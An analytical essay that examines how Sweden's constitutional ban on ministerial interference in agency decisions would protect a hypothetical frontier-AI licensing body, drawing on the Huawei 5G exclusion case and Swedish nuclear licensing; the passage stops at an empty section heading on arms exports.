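# Sweden's ban on ministerial interference and the independence of a frontier AI licensing body

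## What the Swedish ban says and what an AI licensing body would decide

Neither Sweden's government nor its parliament may determine how a state agency rules in a particular case that involves a binding decision about someone's rights or duties or the application of a statute. This ban on ministerial interference is in Chapter 12, Article 2 of the Instrument of Government, which sets out how the Swedish state works and is one of the country's four fundamental laws. Swedes commonly call what it forbids *ministerstyre*, or ministerial rule.

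If a state licensed frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, officials would judge whether each model is safe to release, and the politicians above them might want it released sooner or stopped. Sweden's constitutional ban on politicians interfering in individual cases could help protect those judgments. How much it would help depends on which of the officials' tasks its wording covers, and the wording is a good deal narrower than the ban's reputation suggests.

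### Small ministries, separate agencies

Swedish ministries are small and mostly prepare bills, budgets and the government's own decisions, while agencies apply the law. An agency, such as the police or the tax authority, is a state administrative authority that comes under the government but is separate from the ministries. According to the Government Offices of Sweden's *Public agencies and how they are governed*, the government steers agencies by appointing their heads and by issuing ordinances (general rules that rank below acts of parliament) and appropriation directions, which set each agency's goals, funding and reporting requirements every year.

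Most European states do not separate their whole administration from the ministries in this way, the legal scholar Wenander writes in *Administrative Constitutional Review in Sweden*. Finland shares the Swedish tradition. Denmark, Norway and Iceland place their authorities in a hierarchy under the ministries, though some are independent, according to Wenander's *Administrative Independence in the Nordic States*.

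The arrangement is older than Swedish democracy. Wenander recounts that under the constitution of 1809, agencies and even the courts belonged to the king's sphere of power, and the king acted on the advice of a collective council. Nineteenth-century ministers saw themselves as something like the highest officials in the administration. Parliamentary government turned ministers into politicians, recruited mainly from parliament (Otter Johansson 2012). Agencies now had party politicians above them and no written guarantee of independence. When the government proposed a new constitution in 1973, it conceded that the existing law made it hard to say how far the agencies' freedom went, according to *Frihet i lydnaden* ("Freedom in obedience"), Petersson's 2025 Lund University law thesis on the articles that replaced that law. The present Instrument of Government dates from 1974 and took effect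 in 1975.

Courts seldom rule on those articles. Lawyers instead interpret them using the 1973 bill, government inquiries, parliamentary reports and the decisions of the Parliamentary Ombudsmen. Petersson's thesis goes through that material one phrase at a time. It is a student's work, but it uses the same sources as Swedish constitutional lawyers and notes where they disagree.

### Two rules under one name

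The phrase "ban on ministerial rule" covers two rules that people mix up. The first, in Chapter 7, Articles 3 and 4, requires ministers to decide government business together at government meetings, with at least five of them present. A single minister therefore cannot give an agency any binding order, except in a narrow set of defence matters. The second, in Chapter 12, Article 2, limits what even the whole government may order.

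If a minister e-mails an agency and tells it to buy more computing capacity, the order has no force, because one minister is not the government. Five ministers at a proper meeting could give the same order, and the agency would have to obey. But if every minister attended a meeting and voted to make the agency grant one company's licence, the vote would breach Article 2 even though it satisfied Chapter 7.

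The Government Offices of Sweden present both rules as parts of one ban on ministerial interference. Petersson dislikes applying that label to both because it makes steering sound improper when steering is the government's job, may encourage ministers to be passive, and suggests that agencies have more independence than the law gives them.

### The duty to obey

Article 2 contrasts with the article just before it. Under Chapter 12, Article 1, state agencies "come under the Government" unless they belong to parliament. The Swedish verb is *lyda under*, and *lyda* alone means "obey". According to the 1973 bill, this means agencies must in principle follow both general rules and directives for particular cases. By default, then, the government may instruct an agency, even about a single case, as long as the instruction is lawful.

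Bertil Wennergren, a former judge and Ombudsman, denied this. He argued, partly from an etymological dictionary, that *lyda under* means only "belong under" and creates no duty of obedience. Petersson finds that nearly all inquiries, parliamentary reports and commentaries accept the duty.

The harder question is how broadly to read Article 2 as a limit on agencies' duty to obey the government. If obedience is the main rule and independence the exception, lawyers should read the exception narrowly, as Petersson does. The drafting history supports this reading, since the government rewrote an earlier draft of the article to narrow it. But the article's purpose is to protect the individual whose case the agency decides, and lawyers usually read rules with that purpose broadly. Some scholars also reject the idea that obedience is the main rule and independence the exception. The narrow reading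 has the better support, though nobody has tested it on anything like AI licensing.

### The words of Article 2

Under Article 2 of *The Instrument of Government* (1974), in the English text from the Riksdag (the Swedish parliament), no "public authority, including the Riksdag", and no local council may "determine how an administrative authority shall decide in a particular case". The case must also involve either "the exercise of public authority" over a private person, a company or a municipality, or "the application of law". Unless all these conditions are met, the duty of obedience in Article 1 applies.

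The ban applies to every "public authority", which includes the government, the courts and all other agencies. A security service, like the cabinet, therefore may not dictate another agency's decision. Courts can still overturn the decision on appeal.

The word "determine" caused a long dispute. A government inquiry in 1983 thought that a minister's opinion on a pending case might not breach the ban, because an opinion is not binding. The Chancellor of Justice, the government's senior legal officer, and the agency that administers the courts both objected. They argued that the article protects the individual, and that an attempt to sway the case defeats that purpose even if the agency does not have to obey. Their view has largely prevailed. In one case the Parliamentary Ombudsmen severely criticised a municipal chief executive who had e-mailed the head of the environmental office to suggest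 that the environment board withdraw an appeal, although the chief executive had not, strictly speaking, determined anything. Petersson concludes that influencing counts as determining, and that the ban also covers influence from a single minister or a ministry official. Informal contacts, meaning talks and messages between ministries and agencies that are not formal government decisions, remain lawful, but in protected cases they should convey information and not wishes.

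The constitution contains a stricter model, which gives the central bank, the Riksbank, two protections that ordinary agencies lack. Chapter 9, Article 15 bars other authorities from determining the bank's decisions anywhere in its area of responsibility, including general monetary policy, and forbids the bank to request or receive instructions from anyone.

The ban allows most government steering because it covers only decisions in a "particular case". Whether a rule is general or concerns a particular case depends largely on its form. The minister behind the 1973 bill counted a rule as general if, for instance, it concerned situations of a certain kind or a group described in general terms, and saw no obstacle to new rules aimed at an existing situation. Petersson applies that test to the government's directives under Article 1. On this view, a requirement that names a model is not general,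 but a requirement for all models trained with more than a stated amount of computing power is, even if only one model in the world exceeds that amount when the government adopts it.

The Swedish wording also requires that the agency be deciding in an *ärende*, a matter that it handles towards a formal decision. The English translation has no separate word for this and covers it with "case". The drafters included the word to exclude agencies' practical activity, so the ban protects setting a grade but not teaching, and ordering an employer to fix a workplace but not inspecting it.

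Even then, the ban protects how the agency decides, but not whether it takes up a matter or which official signs the decision. In 1988 the Supreme Administrative Court accepted a government order that the road agency draw up plans for the remaining stretches of motorway between Stenungsund and Uddevalla. The order started the matter but did not settle how the agency should decide it. A year earlier, the government had appointed the Prosecutor-General to lead the stalled investigation into the murder of Prime Minister Olof Palme. Parliament's Committee on the Constitution, which examines how ministers perform their duties, found the appointment lawful because it was closest to an organisational question. It added that the government should take such a step only in the most extreme circumstances.

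The ban covers matters that involve the exercise of public authority or the application of law. The state exercises public authority when it makes a binding decision about someone's rights, benefits or duties. It decides alone, and the person or company depends on the outcome. A standard example is granting a permit for an activity that is otherwise illegal. "Application of law" is vaguer. It covers acts of parliament and the rules that implement them, but not the government's other ordinances. The Committee on the Constitution explained in 1973 that where parliament has laid down the basic norm, the government should not intervene in individual cases. Most matters in this second category also involve the exercise of public authority. The category matters when the other party is the state itself, as when the armed forces need an environmental permit.

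### Who enforces the ban

An agency is free to ignore a forbidden instruction. Petersson treats this as half the point of the article, but grants that an agency head might comply anyway if their term is about to expire or their budget is under discussion.

Outside the agency, enforcement is mostly political and comes after the interference. The Committee on the Constitution has a right to see the government's documents, and it reports to parliament at least once a year. It can criticise a minister but cannot annul an agency's decision, and its members can disagree about what counts as a breach. In 2010 a majority accepted a minister's public remarks that the social insurance agency had misread the sickness insurance rules, while a minority wanted to criticise the minister under Article 2. Parliament can also remove a minister by a vote of no confidence, which a tenth of its members (35 of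 349) must propose and more than half must support. A minister can be prosecuted only for a crime that amounts to gross neglect of duty. The Parliamentary Ombudsmen supervise how agencies and their staff apply the law, so they are more likely to examine an agency that gave in to pressure than the minister who applied it.

A company that loses has fewer options than this list suggests. It cannot start an examination by the Committee. Under the constitution, only parliament's other committees and individual members can do that, so the company would have to persuade one of them. It can complain to the Ombudsmen, but its strongest tool is an appeal. Since the late 1990s, appeals against agency decisions have normally gone to the general administrative courts rather than the government, and those courts can examine whether a decision was suitable as well as lawful. But the court reviews only the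 agency's decision, so proof of pressure from the minister would probably help the company mainly by casting doubt on the agency's reasons. The company could also seek damages from the state if its case was mishandled.

These safeguards work better against pressure to refuse a licence than against pressure to approve one. A company that loses its licence because a minister intervened has good reason to appeal. If the intervention wins it a licence, the company has no reason to appeal, and the people whom an unsafe model might harm would struggle to show that the decision concerned them closely enough to give them a right of appeal. Pressure to approve is at least as worrying for AI safety, and the ban's effect on it depends almost entirely on the agency's willingness to resist and on members of parliament finding out.

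### The licensing body

Sweden has no agency that licenses AI models, so the licensing body here is hypothetical, and its powers and deadlines are assumptions made for comparison. It is an ordinary Swedish agency under the government. An act of parliament forbids developers to release a frontier model without the body's approval, and allows the body to approve a model, refuse it, attach conditions to it or suspend it after release. The body has 30 days to review a release. It may have to suspend a model within hours, for instance when users discover that the model gives working help with an attack on the power grid.

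Putting the duty to hold a licence in an act of parliament is important because, under Chapter 12, Article 8, the government may grant exemptions from ordinances unless an act provides otherwise. If the duty stood only in an ordinance, ministers could lawfully exempt one company's model without contacting the agency. Chapter 2, Article 17 also allows restrictions on the right to trade only to protect pressing public interests, so parliament would have to show that licensing models does so.

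The body's work falls into four kinds, and Article 2 treats them very differently.

| Work | Example | Does the wording cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Individual decisions | Approving, refusing, attaching conditions to or suspending one developer's model | Yes |
| General safety thresholds | The level of capability above which every model needs extra safeguards | No, because no particular case is at issue |
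| Test methods | The standard tests for help with biological weapons | No for the general method; doubtful when the government prescribes a method for one pending model |
| Advice | Guidance to developers, briefings to ministers | No, unless a statute requires the body's opinion in a particular case |

Article 2 most clearly protects individual decisions. An approval or a suspension binds one developer, under a statute, in one case, so it meets every element of the article. If the developer is a state authority, such as a defence agency that wants to release a model it has trained, Article 2 still protects the decision because it also covers the application of law.

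The science of AI safety would enter the licensing system through its thresholds, which have no protection from the government. The government could direct the body to raise or lower them, or replace them with its own by ordinance, as long as the act left room. The Government Offices of Sweden tell the public that a government which thinks an agency has misapplied a law can only seek to have the law amended. But Petersson thinks the constitution also lets the government issue general statements on how an agency should interpret a statute, which the agency would have to follow. Danish and Finnish ministries have comparable instruments. Petersson knows of no Swedish government that has used one since 1974, so the point is untested, but it would matter a great deal to a body whose statute required it to refuse models that pose an "unacceptable" risk without defining the word.

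Testing a particular model before a decision is the hardest task to classify under the ban. Petersson reads the article as protecting the final decision but not the investigation that leads to it. On that reading, the government could lawfully order the body to test a certain model for cyberattack skills first, or to put more staff on it. The broad meaning of "determine" ought to cover an order to use an easier test so that the model passes, because that order settles the result in advance. Many orders would fall between these two, and only a specialist could see how they affect the result. Parliament could leave less room for such orders by writing the main steps of testing into the act, since a 1985 government inquiry held that the government may direct procedure only where no statute regulates it.

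A binding order to take a model offline is protected from ministerial interference even if an official issues it by telephone at night, because a decision's status under Swedish law depends on its content and purpose rather than its form. A request that the developer switch the model off voluntarily counts as non-binding advice, so the government may tell the agency whether to make it. With only hours to act, officials would often try the request first.

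## Huawei and the 5G auction of 2020: an agency decision under commercial and security pressure

A telecoms auction is probably the closest Sweden has come to deciding something like a frontier-model licence. In October 2020 the Post and Telecom Authority (PTS), which licenses radio frequencies, barred mobile operators from building 5G networks with equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. The decision bound private companies under a statute, so the ban on ministerial interference clearly covered it. The security agencies had strong views on the outcome, and the head of one of Sweden's largest companies asked a minister to help change it.

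### Security becomes a licence condition

From 1 January 2020, Sweden's amended Electronic Communications Act allowed PTS to grant a licence only if it could assume the radio use would not harm Sweden's security. PTS could also attach security conditions. It could revoke a licence or change its conditions immediately if the radio use had caused such harm or could be assumed to cause it, according to *Granskningsbetänkande våren 2021* (2021), a report by the Committee on the Constitution. An ordinance required PTS to consult the Security Service and the Armed Forces on security questions.

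The government wrote in its bill that it should be possible to exclude components, suppliers or service staff whose security was too low, and it counted ownership among the possible sources of risk. The ban permits this kind of steering by general rule. Before PTS had to decide on any bidder, parliament had accepted that the agency could exclude a supplier without finding a fault in its products.

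The Security Service and the Armed Forces each concluded independently that Huawei's products in the 5G network would pose considerable and obvious risks to Sweden's security. The Armed Forces pointed to extensive Chinese intelligence gathering against Sweden and to Chinese laws that oblige citizens and companies to assist the intelligence services. The Security Service counted China among the greatest threats. Both assessments appear in *RK 2022:1* (2022), the judgment in which the Administrative Court of Appeal in Stockholm (Kammarrätten i Stockholm) later upheld the decision.

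PTS announced its conditions on 20 October 2020, when it approved four bidders. The bidders could not use Huawei or ZTE products in new installations of "central functions", which included functions in the antenna network, the core network and the systems that operate them. By 1 January 2025, they had to remove such products from existing infrastructure used for the new frequencies and end any reliance of central functions on staff or facilities abroad. PTS was concerned about what a hostile state might make the manufacturer do during the 25-year licence period. It did not claim to have found programming errors or weak encryption in Huawei's equipment.

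### The court challenges

Huawei appealed, and in November PTS halted the auction after a court suspended parts of its decision, as NDTV reported. In December the court of appeal ruled that Huawei had a right to appeal even though it was not a party to the licensing matter. PTS then held the auction on its original conditions on 19 January 2021. Huawei lost in the administrative court in June 2021 and in the court of appeal a year later.

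Under the statute, PTS needed only grounds to assume that harm might follow. Huawei argued that this standard of proof was too low under EU law. Kammarrätten i Stockholm kept the standard but required the assumption to rest on a real, present and sufficiently serious threat, a test from the EU Court of Justice. Kammarrätten found such a threat in the evidence that China was already spying on Sweden and could use Huawei to do so.

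The two courts disagreed about whether PTS should have heard from Huawei before deciding. The administrative court found that PTS had broken its duty to show Huawei the material and let it respond, but upheld the decision because the outcome was not wrong. The court of appeal found no such duty, because PTS had addressed its decision to the operators and Huawei had not applied for anything. Both courts thought PTS had investigated enough, although it had not contacted Huawei first.

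Huawei also opened an arbitration case against Sweden in January 2022 at ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, under the 1982 investment treaty between China and Sweden. A state cannot defend itself there by citing an agency's independence, because international law attributes the agency's acts to the state.

### Ericsson's messages to the trade minister

Much of the commercial pressure to lift the exclusion came from Ericsson, even though it makes the same kind of equipment as Huawei and could have gained from the exclusion. Ericsson feared Chinese retaliation because it had contracts with all three of China's major operators and China accounted for 8 per cent of its revenue.

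Over the first weekend of 2021, the newspaper Dagens Nyheter published text messages between Ericsson's chief executive, Börje Ekholm, and the foreign trade minister, Anna Hallberg. Ekholm had asked the government to "talk" with the telecoms regulator, according to The Local's *Ericsson chief worried about impact of Sweden's ban on Huawei* (2021). He complained that no other EU country had excluded the Chinese companies in this way and said Sweden was currently "a really bad country for Ericsson". MTV Uutiset, a Finnish news service, wrote that he threatened to move the company out of Sweden unless the exclusion was lifted, but according to Fierce Network's *Ericsson CEO lobbied Swedish minister over Huawei ban*, he suggested that Ericsson might leave.

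Hallberg replied that the government could not intervene, because PTS had made the decision on the recommendation of the Security Service and the Armed Forces. She told Dagens Nyheter that she had not been in contact with PTS and would never step in to influence an individual authority's decision, according to The Elec, relaying a Bloomberg report.

The ban worked here roughly as its supporters would hope, but the case is weak evidence of how it works under strong pressure. The account of Hallberg's actions comes from Hallberg. Refusing was also fairly easy, because the government had itself proposed the power to exclude suppliers and its own security agencies had recommended using it. The case cannot show what would have happened if the cabinet had privately agreed with Ericsson. Still, the ban let Hallberg refuse without arguing about whether Ekholm was right, and a chief executive who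 expects that answer has less reason to send the message.

Even if Hallberg had passed the message on, PTS could hardly have acted on it lawfully, because Swedish agencies must not be guided by interests other than those they are there to serve. Its task under the new rules was to protect Sweden's security, not Ericsson's sales in China. PTS made a similar argument in court about a more relevant interest. It agreed that having several equipment suppliers was generally desirable, but argued that the statute did not let this outweigh security. An AI licensing body would be safer from this kind of lobbying if its governing act listed the grounds for a decision and left out the developer's investment plans.

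### What a ministry may tell an agency

Hallberg said she had avoided all contact with PTS, which is more than the law requires. Ministries and agencies talk constantly. The 1973 bill on the constitution did not mention these informal contacts, but government inquiries began to defend them in the 1980s (Jonsson 2006, *Förvaltningens självständighet och förbudet mot ministerstyre*). According to Jonsson, there is broad agreement that officials should handle them with restraint and preferably write them down, especially when an agency is exercising public authority. The contacts do not shift responsibility for a decision.

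In the PTS case, a ministry official could have asked when the auction would take place, whether the agency had enough staff, or whether the new rules were causing problems, but could not have asked PTS to look again at Huawei. The Parliamentary Ombudsmen's criticism of the municipal chief executive's e-mail about an appeal showed that even a suggestion is too much. Messages that consist of true information but still point towards an outcome are harder to judge.

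The constitution requires an agency to keep the foreign minister informed when a question arises that matters for relations with another state (Instrument of Government, Chapter 10, Article 13). The agency must do so early enough for the minister to explain the question's foreign-policy significance before the agency takes a position. In the 1990s the Committee on the Constitution accepted that the foreign ministry may give its assessment in this way in cases about secret documents. The committee reasoned that the ban on ministerial interference forbids anyone to determine an agency's decision but does not stop the agency from gathering views. The Council on Legislation, a panel of senior judges that reviews bills, later found it somewhat unclear how the duty to inform fits with agency independence.

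A foreign minister could therefore have told PTS that excluding Huawei would damage relations with China. Adding that PTS should not exclude Huawei would have been a breach, though an official might have inferred that preference from the warning alone. Konstitutionsutskottet did not settle this point when it reviewed the auction in 2021. The complaint concerned what the government had told parliament's Advisory Council on Foreign Affairs, and the committee mainly reminded the government that strategic foreign-policy questions belong in that council.

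A more recent case resembles what Ekholm asked for. In January 2025 representatives of a foundation e-mailed a state secretary, a minister's political deputy, and asked for a broader reading of the rules for democracy aid through organisations linked to political parties. The foreign ministry then stressed to Sida, the aid agency, the importance of doing what it could for the foundation's application within the rules. In May Sida's director-general wrote to the foundation that the agency now thought the purpose of the aid strategy could be read more broadly. This sequence does not prove that the ministry caused the change, and the ministry had referred to the limits of the rules.

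The Committee on the Constitution (Konstitutionsutskottet) had the case on its agenda in February 2026, according to its *Särskilt protokoll 2025/26:26* (2026). Its *Oppositionspartiernas bedömning avseende granskningsresultat* gives the opposition parties' view of the results, not a finding by the whole committee. The opposition parties accepted that a working state needs informal contacts, through which an agency can learn what the government intends and requires. But they held that these contacts should inform more than steer, and that a ministry should not use them to question an agency's assessments in individual cases. By that standard, praising a flexible reading of the rules while an application is pending comes very close to improper steering.

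The committee is more lenient when a ministry stays silent. Konstitutionsutskottet's 2024/25 *Granskningsbetänkande* covers a case involving the Psychological Defence Agency, which counters foreign disinformation. The agency had told the defence ministry that it might act over a television programme and would at least demand that the broadcaster, TV4, remove some sound clips. The committee thought this information raised reasonable questions about the agency's conduct. But it found no sign that the ministry had taken part in or encouraged any contact with the media, and it did not criticise the government.

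### Records

All these judgements depend on written records. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency that receives information orally must document it as soon as possible if it could matter to a decision. Agencies must normally register official documents as soon as they receive them or draw them up. In 2021 the committee also held that the National Board of Health and Welfare's oral reports to the Government Offices during the pandemic should have been documented, partly so that others could examine them later.

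Huawei's claim of political interference rested largely on a file note written at PTS on 1 October 2019, three months before the new rules took effect. According to Huawei, the note showed that PTS and the Security Service disagreed about the licence conditions and that political guidance had been sought so that the work could continue. Huawei argued that this was steering in a particular case. PTS replied that it had wanted to tell the Government Offices about delays caused by difficult discussions with the security agencies, and that nobody there had ever expressed a view on what the conditions should be.

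Kammarrätten i Stockholm held that the note did not show a lack of independence when PTS made its decisions a year or more later. That reading is reasonable, but it leaves open what, if anything, the Government Offices said in 2019. A written record of any reply would have helped whichever side was right. The gap between the note and the decisions also helped PTS. If officials at a licensing body with 30 days to decide consulted a ministry about a disagreement with the Security Service, they would probably do so in the same month as the decision.

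### Whether the contacts hollow out the ban

The practical case for informal contacts is that ministers answer to parliament for agencies whose work they know mostly second-hand. Jonsson notes that contacts can make administration more efficient and to some extent more predictable, which also benefits citizens. Too little contact can also do harm. In spring 2024 the ministry responsible for Lantmäteriet, the land survey agency, learned of serious security incidents there. The agency's head of protective security said the director-general had not wanted the ministry to know about one of the failings. The opposition parties judged that the minister could have asked for more information and clearer action without undermining the director-general. A licensing body that had let a copy of an unreleased model leak might be just as reluctant to report it, and a minister could ask about it under any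 reading of the ban.

Critics worry that the same conversations let ministers do quietly what they may not do by formal decision. Bertil Wennergren, the former Ombudsman, thought agencies were "sliding" into the Government Offices after parliament and government took a more permissive view of informal contacts in 1987. Novak and Sundström (2026), in *Sverige i skymningsläge*, a think-tank report on how the government used its power between 2022 and 2026, argue that the government can steer how agencies interpret rules through dialogue with their heads and through statements in the media. Larsson (2019), in *Informellt ministerstyre*, a law thesis, finds that lawyers disagree on how far contacts may go but largely agree that ministries and agencies document them poorly and that many agency officials do not know the rules. Official bodies have long recommended training, but the problems have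 lasted at least thirty years.

Nobody knows how often informal contacts change decisions. Jonsson found no empirical studies of the question in 2006, and poor records make such studies hard to carry out. For licensing, though, the critics seem to have the better case. Most of the benefits of informal contact come from discussing budgets, general rules and problems at the agency. While a developer's application is pending, a ministry needs to know little about it beyond the timetable. A rule against all other contact about the application until the decision would therefore lose few of those benefits, though it would need an exception for the foreign minister.

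### How free PTS was from its advisers

The ban protects an agency from other agencies as well as from ministers, and Huawei tried to use it that way. It argued that PTS had accepted the security agencies' demands uncritically and had failed to use its own, greater knowledge of 5G networks. It also alleged that both security agencies had earlier seen no reason to exclude any supplier and had changed their position shortly before the October decision. Huawei did not object to the consultation itself, which the law required.

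The court answered largely on formal grounds. It reasoned that PTS, the Security Service and the Armed Forces are equal agencies under the government, so the consulted agencies had no power to determine PTS's decision. It also found that PTS had not given up its own judgement by taking their views into account. The court dealt with the alleged switch only in a general sentence about Huawei's remaining arguments.

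This meaning of "determine" is narrower than the one lawyers apply to ministers. A minister who wrote to PTS that Huawei had to be excluded would breach the ban even if PTS was free to ignore the letter. The Security Service could write the same thing without breaching the ban, and PTS had to ask for its view. There are decent reasons for the difference, since a consulted agency has a legal basis for its opinion and stays within its own field. But it means the ban gives an agency very little protection against an adviser it is in no position to contradict.

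PTS was not in a position to judge the security threat on its own. The government's bill described the Security Service and the Armed Forces as the agencies that together had the whole picture and access to the information needed to judge the threat. PTS told the court that their opinions naturally had to weigh very heavily. The statute gave those opinions further weight, because PTS could grant a licence only if it could assume that no harm would follow, and two agencies with access to intelligence had told it the opposite.

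PTS had more freedom on the technical questions. It said it was competent to judge what a supplier could do inside a 5G network and whether countermeasures would work, and it answered Huawei's arguments in detail. Huawei had offered customers its source code for inspection, but PTS replied that inspection could not reliably deal with hidden functions planted by the manufacturer. Huawei also said encryption would protect the traffic. PTS answered that the network equipment itself handles the encryption of ordinary calls and text messages, so an attacker with a hidden function there could read them. PTS could probably have chosen narrower conditions or a later removal date if its own analysis had supported them, but unrestricted approval is much harder to imagine.

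Huawei had little chance of rebutting the threat assessment. It submitted legal opinions that China's intelligence law did not have the effects claimed. The court held that Huawei's arguments about Chinese law did not matter, because China's courts were not independent and Chinese agents had in some cases acted outside the law. Its reasoning drew on a government communication to parliament about China, which PTS and the Security Service had cited. A general policy document by ministers thus became evidence in an individual case. The ban on ministerial interference does not prevent this, and a government that wanted to influence a later case could write such a document for that purpose.

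### Classified advice to a licensing body

A body that licenses frontier models would need similar advice, and its ability to check that advice would depend on the danger. If the Security Service warned that a model could help someone attack the power grid, the body could test the model itself, provided it had specialists and was allowed to know what kind of attack to look for. If the warning was that a foreign state could force a developer to hide a harmful function in its model, testing might find nothing without ruling out the danger. The body could then do little to check the warning, which is roughly the position PTS was in with Huawei.

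Unlike Huawei, the developer would be a party to the case as the applicant, so it would have a right to see the material and respond, although secrecy rules could keep the classified parts from it. If the body excluded another company through a condition on the developer's licence, for example by barring a cloud provider from hosting the model, that company would have no such right under the court of appeal's reasoning. It might be able to appeal afterwards, as Huawei did.

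Short deadlines would make the licensing body more dependent on its advisers. PTS and the security agencies had been discussing the licence conditions for at least a year before the decision. In 30 days, the licensing body might be able to question an assessment once. If it had to suspend a model within hours, it would probably have to act on the assessment as it stood. That is tolerable if the suspension is short and the body then examines the evidence properly, but less so if a first warning can keep a model off the market for months.

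A government could also influence the result less visibly, by telling the Security Service what to conclude rather than instructing the licensing body. If an act of parliament requires the Security Service's opinion in each case, the ban should protect that opinion too. The protection is less certain if the duty to consult is in an ordinance, as it was in the 5G case. An instruction to the Security Service meant to settle the licence would arguably still count as determining the licensing body's decision, but it might be classified, and then neither the body nor the developer would be likely to find out.

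To reduce these risks, Parliament could put the duty to consult in the act and require each security agency to state its evidence and its confidence separately from any recommendation. Some of the licensing body's staff would need clearance to read the underlying intelligence, since a body that sees only conclusions can do little except accept or reject them. The body should also have to explain in its own words why the threat justifies the particular condition, the question on which PTS had the most room for independent judgment.

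The duty to inform the foreign minister does not cover everyday dealings with foreign companies, but refusing to license a leading American or Chinese model would almost certainly trigger it. The foreign ministry would then still have a lawful reason to contact the licensing body in the cases where foreign pressure was strongest. The body could ask for the ministry's assessment in writing, so that the Committee on the Constitution could later check whether the ministry had expressed a wish as well as provided information.

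## Nuclear plants, arms exports and Cementa: decisions the Swedish government makes itself

Anna Hallberg could tell Ericsson that the government had no say over Huawei because parliament had given that decision to PTS. Parliament could have given it to the government instead. Article 2 stops others from determining an agency's decisions, but it does not require parliament to give the agency those decisions in the first place. Parliament assigns decisions statute by statute, and it has given several of the weightiest to the government, which does not interfere with an agency by making them.

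Ministers who wanted to control the release of frontier models could therefore try to have the decision moved to themselves, without having to pressure the licensing body. Swedish law already contains several ways to make such a transfer.

### The nuclear waste repository at Forsmark

Swedish power companies must take care of their own nuclear waste and have formed a joint company, SKB, to do it. In March 2011 SKB applied to bury spent fuel at Forsmark, north of Stockholm, in copper canisters packed in clay about 500 metres down in the bedrock. The repository should be ready to close in about 70 years. SKB (2022) put the investment at around 19 billion kronor.

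The Radiation Safety Authority reviewed the application under the Nuclear Activities Act, while the Land and Environment Court in Nacka reviewed it under the Environmental Code. Both prepared the case and gave the government their opinions on 23 January 2018, but neither could give final approval. The agency endorsed the application, according to its *Final repository for radioactive waste and spent nuclear fuel*. The court would accept the repository only if SKB produced more evidence that the canisters would last, because it was still uncertain about corrosion, embrittlement and the effects of radiation.

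SKB sent in more evidence in March 2019. The government asked the agency to comment on it, and in September 2021 asked for comments on two new studies of the canister materials and the results of a long-running experiment. The agency stood by its endorsement both times. On 27 January 2022 the government approved the repository and found that SKB had answered the court's doubts. The environment minister, Annika Strandhäll, spoke of responsibility for people and the environment, but also for "Sweden's long-term electricity production and Swedish jobs" (AFP, *Sweden approves plan to bury nuclear waste*, 2022).

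Environmental groups that monitor nuclear waste objected in MKG's *The Swedish government disregards the opinion of the environmental court*. The title slightly overstates the case, because the court had said yes on a condition and the expert agency thought the evidence was good enough. But ministers judged whether SKB had met the condition, and they considered jobs as well as the evidence on copper.

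The agency kept a role after the political decision because the government made further step-by-step review a condition of the licence. The environmental court issued its permit on 24 October 2024 (Nacka tingsrätt, *Mark- och miljödomstolen ger tillstånd till ett slutförvar för använt kärnbränsle*, 2024), but SKB still could not start tunnelling until the agency had approved a safety report (World Nuclear News, *Environmental permit granted for Swedish repository*). That approval is an agency decision, so Article 2 protects it.

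### Nuclear licensing since June 2026

Since 17 June 2026, a company that wants to build a nuclear facility can choose between two procedures. One is close to what SKB went through. Under the Environmental Code, as amended in Svensk författningssamling (2026), the official statute book, the government still examines whether the facility is permissible. The Radiation Safety Authority still sends the government the applications it is to decide, along with the authority's own opinion, under Svensk författningssamling's *Förordning om ändring i förordningen (1984:14) om kärnteknisk verksamhet* (2026).

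The new procedure involves ministers at the start. *Lag om regeringens godkännande av kärntekniska anläggningar* (Svensk författningssamling, 2026) lets the government approve a planned facility if the benefits of that type of activity outweigh the drawbacks, the site is not unsuitable for emergency planning, and there are ways to deal with the waste. The municipalities concerned must normally agree. Ministers may decline to examine an application.

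Once the government has approved a facility, the Radiation Safety Authority decides on the nuclear licence. Its decision can be appealed to a land and environment court, under Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i lagen (1984:3) om kärnteknisk verksamhet* (2026). The company also needs the authority's permission before safety-related work on the site, before trial operation and before routine operation. Under the reform, ministers therefore have their say earlier and no longer make the later safety decision, at least when the company chooses this procedure.

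The government argued in its bill, *En mer ändamålsenlig prövning av kärntekniska anläggningar* (Regeringen, 2026), that an early political answer would remove some of the risk from a project and help attract investors. Protecting the agency was not its main aim. It conceded that the whole process might not become shorter. Three environmental courts questioned the need for the change, and the Social Democrats moved to reject the bill (Riksdagen, 2026).

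Under the older procedure, the environmental court must accept the government's finding that a facility is permissible, but under the new one, the government's approval does not change the court's own examination.

### The democratic case for ministers

The drafters of the Environmental Code wanted the government to weigh environmental protection against employment and regional policy. Above all, they wanted a politically accountable body to decide, as the Supreme Administrative Court (Högsta förvaltningsdomstolen) recounts in its ruling on the repository, *HFD 2023 Not 15* (2023).

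That argument applies well to frontier models. Suppose a model speeds up drug discovery but also makes cyberattacks easier. Tests can measure both effects, but they can't determine how much risk the public should accept for the benefit. The head of the licensing body has no electoral mandate to decide that. A formal government decision also leaves a record that the Committee on the Constitution can review, which makes it far better than a minister getting the same result through a private conversation with an agency head.

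But voters can hold ministers responsible only if they can tell in time whether the decision was a good one. The ministers who approved the repository will have left office long before it closes. A bad decision about a model could do harm much sooner, but an attack might be hard to trace to a particular model, while voters would immediately see the investment that came with the approval. Ministers can also share the blame with the experts who advised them.

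Courts review government decisions less fully than agency decisions. Nobody can appeal a government decision in the ordinary way, but the Supreme Administrative Court can review whether it was lawful. The review covers the facts and the evidence, but is limited in principle to the objections the applicant raises. The court can annul the decision but not replace it with its own. In the repository case, it noted that the Environmental Code's precautionary rules were general and left the government considerable discretion, and it found that the government had not exceeded it. An AI statute that forbade "unacceptable" risks would probably give ministers at least as much discretion.

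Some environmental groups could ask for a review of the repository decision because Sweden has given them that right under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public participation in environmental decisions. AI safety groups have no such treaty, so quite possibly nobody could ask for a review if the government approved a dangerous model.

The new nuclear procedure suggests a better division of labour. Politicians could decide in advance whether the country accepts models with a certain ability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws without human help. The licensing body could then decide whether a particular model's safeguards were good enough. This leaves the value judgement to politicians, whom voters can remove, and the measurements to specialists. It works only if the body can still refuse to license a model after politicians have accepted its abilities.

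### Arms exports: the agency hands up the hard cases

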